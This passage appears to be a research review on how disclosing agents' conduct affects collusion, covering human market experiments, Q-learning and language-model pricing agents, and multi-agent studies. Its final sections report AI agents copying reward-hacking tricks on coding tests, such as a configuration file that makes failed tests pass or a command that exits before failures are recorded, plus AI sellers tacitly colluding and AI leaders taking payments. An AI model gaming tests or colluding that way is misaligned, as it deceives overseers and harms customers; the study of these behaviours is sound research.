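The effects go in the directions the reconciliation predicts, but the evidence is much better for seeing profits than for seeing actions. Journals may prefer to publish experiments in which information matters, so Fiala and Suetens repeated the analysis without the studies that had varied what players could see. Seeing profits still reduced collusion, but the effect of seeing totals changed direction. They give no estimate for seeing individual actions in markets.

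Even in the full set of market studies, the effect of seeing individual actions falls to 0.16 and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how much the players stood to gain from colluding. One difficulty is that experimenters have usually shown actions and profits together, so few cases separate the two. In public-goods games, the increase of about six points from seeing actions remained after this check.

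It is also uncertain whether imitation explains the effect of seeing rivals' profits. Seeing them might instead make players more selfish or resentful of unequal earnings. If players learn by copying, the effect should be missing in the first round, before they have anyone to copy. It was missing in the first round of public-goods games. In markets, the first-round estimate was −0.48, about as large as some of the estimates for the whole game, but it was too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

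Players may use profit information differently when they can talk. Fiala and Suetens cite an experiment by Gomez-Martinez and colleagues in which seeing rivals' profits led to more collusion once the firms could communicate.

### What happens in longer games

Most of these games lasted about 50 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, players chose quantities for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. They didn't know how profits depended on output, but after every round they saw what each firm had produced and earned. Within 50 rounds, the markets were highly competitive, as in the earlier experiments. After about 100 rounds, output began to fall, and it eventually reached highly collusive levels.

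The players could see one another's profits throughout, so this result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to publish profits to keep markets competitive. The result may apply only to small groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran 1,200 rounds with four firms and concluded that "four remain many", meaning that four firms are still too many to collude.

### Noisy signals

Other experiments vary how accurately players can observe each other's actions. *Collusion as public monitoring becomes noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting. Each game lasted ten rounds on average and ended at random, so players never knew which round would be the last. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor.

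In Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment, both players saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they cooperated, but they didn't see each other's choices. Aoyagi and Fréchette tested five levels of noise in this number, from none to so much that it gave no information about the players' choices, and added a one-round game for comparison.

Cooperation fell as the noise increased. As players gained experience, they cooperated more when there was little noise and less when there was a lot. At high noise they cooperated no more than in the one-round game. The levels of cooperation matched the theory less well. At low noise, players cooperated less than they could have sustained, and at high noise they sometimes cooperated, though the theory predicts no cooperation.

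A moderate amount of noise may have little effect on cooperation. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, again with two players and an average of ten rounds. In the first, players saw each other's actual choices. In the other two, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals in the public version, and each saw only the signal about the other player in the private version. In their 2015 working paper, they report comparable rates of cooperation in all three.

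The players managed this by being slower to punish. If both always cooperate, there is a 19% chance in any round that at least one of the two signals is wrong. Players who saw both signals and stopped cooperating for good at the first bad one would therefore cooperate for only about five rounds on average. In the noisy versions, the most common cooperative strategies let a single bad signal pass. Two false signals in a row about the same player take 110 rounds on average to appear, so waiting for a second bad signal avoids most accidental punishments, but it also lets an occasional defection go unpunished.

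An overseer who blurs a log to stop agents from coordinating would therefore have to blur it heavily. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, which Aoyagi and colleagues cite, players cooperated less at the higher of two levels of noise in their private signals. Delay had even less effect than mild noise. In an experiment by Cason and Khan, which Aoyagi and Fréchette describe, contributions to a public good did not differ significantly when players learned of past actions late. This fits the calculation that patient parties can tolerate a fairly long detection lag.

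Cooperation was much more fragile when players kept changing partners. Duffy and Ochs, whose results Aoyagi and colleagues reproduce, put players in groups of six or 14 and matched them with a different member each round. Nobody could see how a partner had treated others, and cooperation broke down. Many AI agents will also deal with changing counterparties. A public log that identified each agent would show how it had treated others, which might help agents sustain honest dealing or collusion.

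### Past conduct and future plans

Potters (2009), in *Transparency about past, present and future conduct*, recounts how Arthur Eddy's *The New Competition* made the case for competitors exchanging price information to keep prices stable. In the 1930s the US National Recovery Administration approved some 400 associations for this purpose. Potters's review of the experiments distinguishes information about what firms have done, are doing and will do. For an AI agent, these correspond roughly to a log of completed actions, a live feed of current offers and a statement of its plans.

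Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2020) compared the effects of sharing verifiable information about past conduct and sending non-binding messages about future conduct. Players ran firms that chose quantities in several markets and could profit by dividing the markets between them. Information about past conduct raised prices only slightly, but messages about future conduct raised them substantially. This supports the view that sellers find it harder to agree on a pattern of conduct than to police it.

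It also suggests that agents' written reasoning is the riskier part of a log. If an agent knows that its rivals can read its reasoning, it can choose what to tell them, as these players could.

### From students to companies and AI agents

Using students is probably not the main weakness of these experiments. According to the Dutch economics journal ESB, experiments with professionals usually give results similar to those with students.

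The number of rounds is a bigger concern. An agent that resets its price every five minutes would complete Huck and colleagues' 40 rounds in under three and a half hours, and 1,200 rounds in just over four days. If output falls after 100 rounds in the longer games, the competitive phase could end before anyone looks at the log.

The number of players also matters for collusion, but perhaps less than some experiments suggest. According to Huck and colleagues, collusion is frequent in experiments with two firms, rare with three and virtually absent with four. This would make the two-player prisoner's dilemma a poor guide to larger markets. But adding firms usually also changes how much each gains by colluding. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2022) held constant both the incentives and the prominence of the collusive choice,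 and found that group size had no direct effect on average output or profit.

The finding that noise reduces cooperation may well carry over to AI agents, because it follows from the incentives and not just from human habits. Agents might tolerate more noise than people do, though, because software can keep a long record of signals and test it statistically. The effect of showing profits is less likely to carry over. In Huck and colleagues' symmetric markets, players could have worked out rivals' profits from the rivals' outputs, so showing the profits probably changed what players paid attention to more than what they could know. An agent with reasonable estimates of its rivals' costs can do that calculation every round, even if profits aren't published.

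Even if AI agents do imitate, publishing profits might have little effect in markets where they set prices. Suetens and Potters reviewed four experiments that covered both price and quantity competition and found more tacit collusion when players chose prices. When Huck and colleagues had players choose prices, seeing rivals' profits hardly made them more competitive.

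## Market experiments with pricing algorithms and language models

Two agents that both charge $30 for a kettle that costs them $20 may do so for different reasons. Each may keep its price high because it expects the other to notice a price cut and respond, or each may add 50% to its cost whatever the other does. Customers pay the same either way, but the two cases call for different disclosure rules. Hiding the agents' actions from each other can remove the cause of the high price if they enforce it by watching each other. If each applies a fixed markup, hiding their actions has no effect, and the agents' instructions or training would have to change instead.

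Observers can rarely tell from prices alone whether agents are coordinating, because when coordination works, no agent cuts its price, so there is no reaction to a cut to observe. An experimenter can force one agent to cut its price and see how the other responds.

Most of the pricing experiments use the same simulated market. Two sellers each pay $1 per unit, and customers can buy from either one or not at all. The cheaper seller gets more customers. If each seller maximizes its own profit in a single period, both charge $1.47. A single owner of both sellers would charge about $1.92.

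### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Q-learning is an old and simple way for a program to learn from experience. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it might face and a column for every action it could take. In the pricing experiments, the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates what the seller will earn, now and later, if it charges a particular price in a particular situation.

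After every period, the program moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate based on what the seller just earned and the best entry in the row for the new situation. Suppose the entry is 6.00, the seller earns 0.34, and the best entry in the new row is 6.20. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new estimate is 0.34 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.23. A program that moves 15% of the way there changes the entry to 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes tries a random price, and does so less often as it learns.

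In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

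Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and got much the same result. Their Q-learners charged about $1.80 on average. When one was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the forced cut lost money.

This looks like enforced coordination, except that when Tran and Yu forced a seller to raise its price, the rival responded with a cut of about the same size as before. A strategy for protecting a high price would have no reason to punish a rise. The programs seem to have learned to start a price war after any departure from the usual pattern, and researchers still dispute how much of this behaviour is strategy and how much is an accident of the learning process.

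Q-learners also need a lot of training. Tran and Yu's sellers played 2.5 million periods, which would take nearly 24 years if they set prices every five minutes.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), by Calvano and colleagues, the programs could monitor each other only through a noisy market price, as in Green and Porter's model. Given enough time, they still learned to collude. They responded to low prices with temporary price wars, whether the cause was a rival's cheating or weak demand. Noise in a record therefore may not stop programs from using it to coordinate.

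### Restraint by mistake

Tran and Yu also put Q-learners into a simulated asset market. Each period, two traders learn the asset's true value, while other traders place random orders. A dealer sees only the total of all orders and moves the price in proportion to it. A trader that orders a lot moves the price against both itself and its rival, so the two earn the most combined if both order less than they would in competition.

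The Q-learning traders' orders were 86% of the way from the competitive level to this joint optimum, which looks like a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to order more, the other did not respond, and the deviation was profitable. Traders that optimized only for the current period, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, ordered even less.

The restraint came from a flaw in how the programs learned. The random orders sometimes made a large order lose money. The program then lowered its estimate of that order's profit and stopped trying it, so it never corrected the estimate, even though such orders were usually profitable. The restraint disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

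In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Banchio and Skrzypacz had Q-learning bidders compete in repeated auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The bidders learned to bid well below what the item was worth to them, but they bid more competitively when the auctioneer told them the lowest bid that would have won. At first sight this contradicts Stigler, because that figure reveals something about a rival's conduct.

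Suppose a bidder values an item at $10, offers $3, and loses to a rival's bid of $4. If the bidder doesn't see the rival's bid, it learns only that $3 earned nothing. If it does, it can work out that a bid of $5 would have earned it $5 and a bid of $6 would have earned it $4. It can then raise its estimates for bids it had stopped making because it underestimated what they would earn. Disclosure can therefore weaken a profitable pattern of low bidding if agents kept to it out of ignorance. Agents that already understand the auction have less to learn from the disclosure and may use the information in other ways.

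### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without millions of periods of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each seller in a simulated market its own copy of GPT-4 and told it to maximise long-run profit. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own sales, and could write plans and observations to read in the next period. Nobody told the agents to collude or told them that their rival was a computer program.

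Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version ended by repeating that long-run profit mattered, while another mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. The first version led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

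In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that wording had the same effect, but prices were lower. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the wording emphasized long-run profit, compared with 29% when it included the reminder about sales.

Fish and colleagues think that the agents kept prices high partly because they feared price wars. To test this, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes that warned against starting a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The researchers also found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the agents rewarded high prices and punished low ones.

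The altered notes show that concern about a price war raises prices. They don't show that the rival would start one, since an agent can expect a punishment that nobody would carry out.

The correlation between prices is weaker evidence. According to Tran and Yu's summary of the original GPT-4 results, even under the prompt wording with the stronger effect, a 10-cent lower price from one seller was associated with a price only about one cent lower from the other in the next period. Sellers that never punish also follow each other's prices, because a seller's most profitable price falls when its rival's price does. In the same kind of market, Tran and Yu found a correlation twice as strong between agents they had told to care only about current profit.

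### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu's test avoids this problem. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes. In the copy, they replace one agent's chosen price with a lower one for a single period, then let both markets continue. Both markets use the same random draws, so any lasting difference comes from the cut. For example, suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the test lowers one seller's price to $1.63 in the copy. A rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the next period of the copy and still charge $1.81 in the original.

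A smaller price cut in response may be ordinary competition. In this market, a seller that maximises only its current profit responds to a rival's price cut with one 29% to 44% as large, which is 5 to 8 cents in the example. Tran and Yu call a response punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the deviation is unprofitable.

They also change the units. If they multiply all costs and values by ten, sellers that understand the market should multiply their prices by ten too. A seller that always adds 50 cents to its cost looks competitive when the unit cost is $1. When the cost is $10, the competitive markup is $4.73, and the same seller earns almost no profit.

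Nine models set prices from instructions alone, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Most of the others changed their relative prices when the currency changed. Microsoft's Phi-4 charged nearly the monopoly price when a unit cost $1, and slightly less than the competitive price when it cost $10. This is hard to explain as collusion, since colluding would be equally profitable in either currency. Several of the other eight models wrote about price wars, but none retaliated when a rival cut its price.

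Hiding a rival's actions is the wrong remedy for prices like Phi-4's. Changing the agents' instructions or rewards is more promising, although a warning may not be enough. Garra found that a written warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, which fits the earlier calculation that fines can break a pattern agents would otherwise keep to.

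GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched a 10% cut in full in the next period, and one of the plans it wrote for itself was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of the high-price markets with the same history and plans, but told the agents that only current profit counted. The rival now matched about 40% of a cut, close to what would be expected under ordinary competition. The full matching in the original market therefore depended on the agents valuing future profit, as the theory of repeated games requires.

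Even so, GPT-5.2 rarely reached a cartel's prices. In two of eight runs, both sellers settled at a steady price between the competitive and monopoly levels ($1.81 and $1.87). In the other six, they charged too little, charged more than a monopolist would, or had not settled by the end. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, which could be due to chance. Tran and Yu tested no other company's most advanced models in this market, and stronger models than GPT-5.2 have since appeared, so these results may not hold for them.

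### What agents learn from their training rivals

A company might also train its pricing agent by letting it practise. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to do this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They ran the same session several times and trained the model to favour the answers that earned more than average. What the model learned depended on the rival it practised against.

The pricing agent learned, by competing against copies of itself, to charge 50 cents more than its cost and ignore its rival. The resulting price is close to the competitive price, but only in the currency used in training.

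Against a program that always copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high because the program would match any cut one period later. Tran and Yu then paired the trained model with a copy of itself. Both sellers charged $2.00, slightly more than a monopolist would, and earned about 50% more than under competition. When Tran and Yu forced one seller to cut its price, its profit rose because the other had not learned to retaliate and kept its price unchanged.

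The remaining training rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25% in about half of the periods, unless the model had recently answered a cut with a costly price war. In all nine training runs, the model learned to match the cuts. In seven of them, two copies of the trained model then charged high prices when competing with each other, again usually $2.00. But matching made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of the nine runs. In two others, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

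| Sellers | Average price | Share of a forced cut that the rival matched | What Tran and Yu found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | $1.80 | 130% | punishment |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions only | $2.31 | 9% | price depends on the units |
| gpt-oss-20b, instructions only | $1.53 | 23% | near competitive, but depends on the units |
| GPT-5.2, instructions only | $2.03, varying widely | 101% | punishment, but rarely a stable cartel |
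| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against itself | $1.50 | 0% | fixed markup |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a price-copier | $2.00 | 0% | high prices without enforcement |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a cheat | $2.00 in most runs | 100% | enforcement in four of nine runs |

Even in the four successful runs, enforcement was weak. In the run Tran and Yu describe most fully, price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when matched, while a 20% cut lost money. The model never learned to respond with a price war, which would have stopped the cheating, because it almost never tried one. Each run tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into one in ten responses during training, the model learned to use them, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations like those where they had been inserted.

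A regulator who saw only prices could not distinguish between the two pairs that charge $2.00. Hiding each seller's price from the other should disrupt the pair that matches cuts, but it should have little effect on the pair that trained against a price-copier, because those sellers already ignore each other's cuts. They learned to charge high prices because their training rival could see and copy their prices, and they would already have this habit before anyone hid their prices on a real market.

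### Hiding traders' orders from each other

The clearest test of hiding actions comes from the asset market. Tran and Yu told two traders, both copies of Qwen3-8B, to keep their orders to a small agreed size. If one trader exceeded it, the other was to punish it by trading heavily in the next period. In one version, each trader could see the other's orders. In another, each saw only the total order flow, which included the random orders, and had to punish whenever the total was suspiciously high.

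When orders were visible, the traders clearly punished a forced deviation. The rival's response was 0.34 on Tran and Yu's measure of trading intensity. When only the total was visible, the response was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The traders also punished each other by mistake. They had agreed on a combined trading intensity of 0.70, but random orders triggered so many punishments that the combined intensity averaged 0.97 even when nobody had deviated.

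Green and Porter's model would predict both failures. At the cartel's level of trading, a trader's most profitable deviation changes the total by only about a quarter of the typical size of the random orders, so most suspicious totals do not come from cheating. The result is limited because Tran and Yu imposed the punishment rule, the model was small, and the rule used only one period's total at a time. An agent that added up the totals from many periods could detect persistent cheating much more reliably.

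Without instructions to punish, the language-model traders didn't do so, even when they could see each other's orders. Tran and Yu found no significant response in 24 such tests. Instead, seeing a rival's orders led Qwen3-8B to trade more and more aggressively, which reduced its profits. The students who chose quantities in Huck and colleagues' experiment reacted similarly, although Tran and Yu don't establish that their traders were imitating anyone.

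Letting agents communicate had mixed effects. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* that sellers colluded more when they could communicate directly. Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders send a short message each period, and about four out of five messages proposed acting together. But the traders never threatened to punish anyone, and they traded more aggressively than traders that couldn't communicate.

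### When one seller can't see the other

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only one of two sellers can see the other's prices. The sellers used a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same simulated market. When both could see each other's past prices, their prices settled at about $1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. When one could see only its own prices, sales and profits, the average price fell to about $1.58, or 7% above the competitive price.

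Keppo and colleagues explain this with a repeated game in which detection is uncertain. Whether a seller cuts its price depends on how well the other seller can see the cut. Taking the price history away from one agent therefore frees its rival to undercut, as happened in the run they describe in detail. The agent without the history chose $1.60 and stayed there. Its rival tried a higher price, got no response, and then experimented with undercutting before settling at $1.55.

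In Melbourne, by contrast, petrol margins rose after Coles lost access to its rivals' live prices. The same mechanism could explain both results. In Keppo and colleagues' market, a seller whose rival holds its price at $1.60 earns the most by charging about $1.53, so both sellers can charge more than $1.47 without colluding. Byrne and colleagues proposed this mechanism for Melbourne, where it may have raised prices because competition had regularly driven margins to almost nothing. In the experiment, it replaced a more profitable form of coordination, so prices fell.

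GPT-5-mini was affected less. Two sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price with full information, and still charged 42% more when one couldn't see the other's prices. Each condition had only five runs. Keppo and colleagues never hid prices from both agents, so the experiment can't show how much of the original increase depended on observation.

Other differences between agents mattered too. Pairing a patient agent with one that cared only about current profit reduced the increase from 22% to 10%. A language model and a Q-learner never settled on a stable price. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one hardly reduced prices, because the smaller one learned to follow the larger one's lead. A disclosure rule that works in a market of varied agents might therefore fail if all the firms bought the same agent.

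Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of sellers, and report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. With five sellers, their demand formula gives a competitive price of about $1.31. The agents' price of $1.51 was 15% above that, even though the five agents didn't converge on one price.

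### Revealing what a deal is worth

The experiments so far hide or reveal what agents did. An agent's log might also contain its user's limits. For example, a buyer might tell an agent to aim for $500 but go up to $1,000 if necessary. The agent needs to know the $1,000 limit, but a seller who saw it would have little reason to accept less.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure of this kind with ten recent language models. In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price for one unit of a good. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded only if the buyer bid at least as much as the seller asked. In one condition the agents knew the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost, and in another they knew everyone's exact values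 and costs.

With several models, agents realised much less of the possible gains when they had exact figures instead of rankings. The share fell from 94.6% to 64.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 agents and from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7 agents. The market still paired buyers and sellers who could both have gained, but the agents demanded too much from each other. Suppose a buyer values a kettle at $40 and it costs the seller $20. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may offer $22 while the seller asks $38, and they miss a trade that would have gained them $20 in total.

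The harm came from agents competing over the gains from trade, not from collusion. They traded only once, so they could not punish one another. The comparison is between exact figures and rankings, so it doesn't show that secrecy is best.

The same information helped some models in other settings. When two agents negotiated an exchange of two kinds of goods, having exact values instead of rankings raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72.1% to 85.6%. GPT-6 Sol's share fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, because agents more often held out for deals that favoured themselves and wasted part of the total. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better with exact values, probably because good exchanges were harder to find.

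These results suggest treating an agent's private limits separately from its actions. A record could show that an agent paid $600 without showing that it would have paid $1,000. Whether to hide completed transactions was the question in the pricing experiments, and these results give no reason to do so.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied real petrol stations in Germany. The stations could already see their rivals' prices, which Germany's price database had been publishing for several years, when pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations didn't announce that they were using the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in their pricing, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to rivals.

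Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only if both adopted the software. Stations with no local competitor saw no rise when they adopted it. If the software simply tended to overcharge, as several language models did in Tran and Yu's tests, margins should also have risen at those stations and where only one of two competitors adopted it. The increase evidently depended on how the two programs responded to each other.

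This still doesn't prove that they were enforcing a high price. As Tran and Yu note, software that reacts quickly to rivals can raise prices without collusion. Telling the two apart requires knowing how a station would respond to a price cut that its rival never made, and nobody can copy a petrol station and its customers to find out. Tran and Yu suggest testing the software in a replica of its market, or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing them with similar ones, though either would be less precise than their own experiment. Both explanations require each station to see the other's prices, which the software could read from the public database within minutes.

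## What AI agents do when they see one another's conduct

A seller that keeps its price high needs its rivals to do the same, but an AI agent can break many other rules on its own. A coding agent, for example, can tamper with a test without its teammates' cooperation, though seeing how they behave may still affect whether it does.

Agents that see one another's conduct may punish any agent that stops taking part in a shared violation, as colluding sellers do, or they may copy a shortcut that they see succeed. Honest agents can also warn the others about an agent that cheats, or report it, which is norm enforcement. A log that every agent can read makes all three easier, but only norm enforcement helps the overseer.

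### A leader who accepts payments

Baltaji and Varshney tested disclosure in a public-goods game with five players, one of whom could fine the others. In each round every player receives 10 points and decides how many to pay into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund and divide it equally. A player that contributes c, when the contributions add up to C, earns

10 − c + ρC,

less any fine, and adjusted for any payments between players. Here ρ is what each player gets back for every point in the fund. The experiment used values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

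Suppose ρ is 0.5. If all five players contribute everything, the total contribution C is 50 and each earns 25. If one of them keeps its 10 points, C falls to 40, and the free rider earns 30 while the others earn 20. If nobody contributes, each earns 10. The leader can make free riding unprofitable with a fine of more than 5 points. But the free rider can offer the leader 1 point to avoid the fine. If the leader accepts and imposes no fine, the free rider earns 29 and the leader earns 21 instead of 20.

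The same player led for all 15 rounds. Some games allowed payments, some did not, and in a further set a scripted player contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Baltaji and Varshney ran each version with and without disclosure. Without disclosure, members saw their own results and any offers they were involved in. With it, everyone saw a history of each player's contributions, every offer to the leader, the leader's answers and the fines. The leader could see all the contributions either way, so disclosure mainly informed the other members.

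In each of the 4,320 games, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 played all the unscripted roles. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own earnings, and some leaders also had a duty to the group. The table covers the games that allowed payments, and "n.s." marks effects that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Leader's goal | Effect of disclosure on group earnings | Same, with the scripted free rider |
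|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | own and group earnings | −1.5% (n.s.) | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | group earnings first | −2.0% (n.s.) | −3.5% (n.s.) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | own earnings | +3.7% (n.s.) | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | own and group earnings | +0.8% (n.s.) | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | group earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Disclosure lowered earnings in all six rows when the scripted free rider was present, and had no consistent effect otherwise. The percentages make the losses look smaller because five players who contribute nothing still earn 50 points a round between them. In the worst case, disclosure reduced group earnings from 72.2 points to 61.2, a loss of about half of what the group had gained by cooperating.

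In the GPT-5.6 Luna games, members could reduce their fines by paying the leader. Without disclosure, leaders who cared only about their own earnings fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they offered the leader nothing, but only 1.8 points if they made an offer. Leaders who were supposed to put the group first were also more lenient toward members who made offers. Disclosure let the other members see this. With the scripted free rider present, disclosure multiplied the other members' own offers by between 9 and 16, though from an average of at most 0.05 points a round. Under self-interested leaders, their contributions halved, from 6.3 points to 3.2.

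Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered payments, and its leaders usually kept fining those who did. The problem here was probably that members could see one player contributing nothing round after round, whatever the leader did. Disclosure cut members' contributions by 38% under leaders who put the group first. Fines added to the losses because fined points leave the game.

A free rider lowers the group's earnings even if no other agent reacts, because its own contribution is missing. Baltaji and Varshney subtract this loss to estimate how much the other agents' reactions reduced earnings. For GPT-5.6 Luna with a self-interested leader, the remaining loss was 2.3% of group earnings without disclosure and 12.1% with it.

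This supports the idea that members learned from the record that contributing was foolish. But the experiment disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so it doesn't show which of these they learned it from. When the game allowed no payments, GPT-5.6 Luna groups earned between 1% and 6% more with disclosure than without, although Baltaji and Varshney don't test that difference. Seeing one another's contributions may therefore have been harmless unless members could also see that their leader was corrupt.

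The experiment's most important limit is that only the players saw the record, so no outside overseer could act on it. Members who saw the leader taking payments could not replace it, reverse its fines or complain to anyone. The experiment therefore measures the harm of informing the agents but not the main supposed benefit of a public log. Baltaji and Varshney cite an experiment by Seyedin and colleagues in which leaders had to win elections and full disclosure of the results made them keep their promises.

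### The same game with people

Baltaji and Varshney adapted their game from an experiment with people. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) explains the thinking behind that experiment, which Muthukrishna and three colleagues published in 2017. They recruited 274 people in Canada, who played in groups of four to seven. Each round, a new, randomly chosen leader could punish each player, accept that player's payment or do nothing. Allowing payments cut contributions to the fund by 25%.

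The researchers then disclosed everything the leader did, along with an anonymous list of contributions and payments. Contributions rose in three of the four settings, those where the leader could punish heavily or the fund paid a high return. The largest gain came with strong leaders and low returns, where contributions recovered almost to the level seen without payments. With weak leaders and low returns, full disclosure had no effect on contributions, and disclosing only the leader's own contribution slightly reduced them.

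Muthukrishna's explanation is that transparency shows people what others are doing. If most people are paying bribes and nobody can stop it, the sensible response is to pay too, so transparency "tells you the price of the bribe" rather than discouraging it.

Disclosure helped people more often than it helped AI agents, but the two experiments differ in several ways. The people saw figures without names, while the agents could see which player had done what. In the human experiment, the leaders changed every round and no scripted player set a bad example. Baltaji and Varshney also average their results over strong and weak leaders and over high and low returns, so readers can't tell from their figures whether disclosure helped agents in the same conditions in which it helped people.

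### Copying a cheat

Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a teammate's accepted cheat, also tested whether a cheat can spread through a large organisation. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave each network a programming problem with a faulty test. In each round, an agent could see six neighbours' latest code, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code.

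On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, although a planted agent was cheating there too. Vaid doesn't explain the difference. These are only two problems, and their results were opposite, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to how fast cheating would spread elsewhere.

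Agents could copy a cheat because its acceptance looks like permission or because it shows them a method that works, and Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Among agents shown no cheat, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

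But seeing how to cheat also mattered. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. An overseer who catches a cheat but leaves the working code where other agents can read it may therefore still help the cheat spread. Removing the responsible agent's name would not solve this, because an anonymous snippet also raised cheating among agents working alone, from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

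Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that a cheat spreads more easily when it looks like ordinary work. They trained two small models that learned to cheat on coding tests, then gave other agents those models' code as reference material for new tasks. One model mostly added a configuration file that made failed tests appear as passes, and the other mostly inserted a command that ended the test program before it could record a failure. When shown five examples, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the first trick in 74% of its submissions and the second in 15%. Hu and colleagues point out that the configuration file resembles normal testing equipment, while the bare command has no obvious connection to the task.

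GPT-5.5 copied almost nothing in the same test. Vaid found the reverse ranking, with several OpenAI models copying cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 never doing so. The model versions and tasks differ, so an overseer can't assume that a model that resists imitation in one setting will do so in another. Low copying can also mean that a model failed to understand the trick. On hard tasks, some cheats passed from one agent's code to the next and persisted after the original cheating agent had left. In one set of these chains, justifications in the code also became more frequent and more persuasive.

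Merely hearing that a teammate has cheated seems to have a smaller effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents from seven models in teams of three and gave them coding tasks that no honest agent could complete. When a scripted teammate posted nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. When it posted a message saying that it had cheated and that everyone does, 66.2% did. When its message instead said that it had left a faulty test failing and explained why, 55.7% did.

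These averages hide differences between models, some of which behaved the same way whatever a teammate wrote. The cheating message also changed how agents justified cheating. Among those that cheated, 13.7% called it normal after reading the message, compared with 3.4% of those whose teammate was silent. Vaid's agents saw much more than a sentence, since they had working code, often with a label showing that the system had accepted it.

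### Warnings and reports from honest agents

In Vaid's networks, honest agents who could see the faulty test sometimes posted warnings about it. Where they did, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% where they stayed silent. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

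This may help explain what Paglieri and colleagues saw in September 2026, when they studied teams of AI agents doing research together. According to Baltaji and Varshney, the agents' shared channels let cheating spread from one agent to another, but also let honest agents detect the fraud, organise resistance and enforce norms. Vaid adds that the agents who reported a cheat to the others lacked the tools to stop it.

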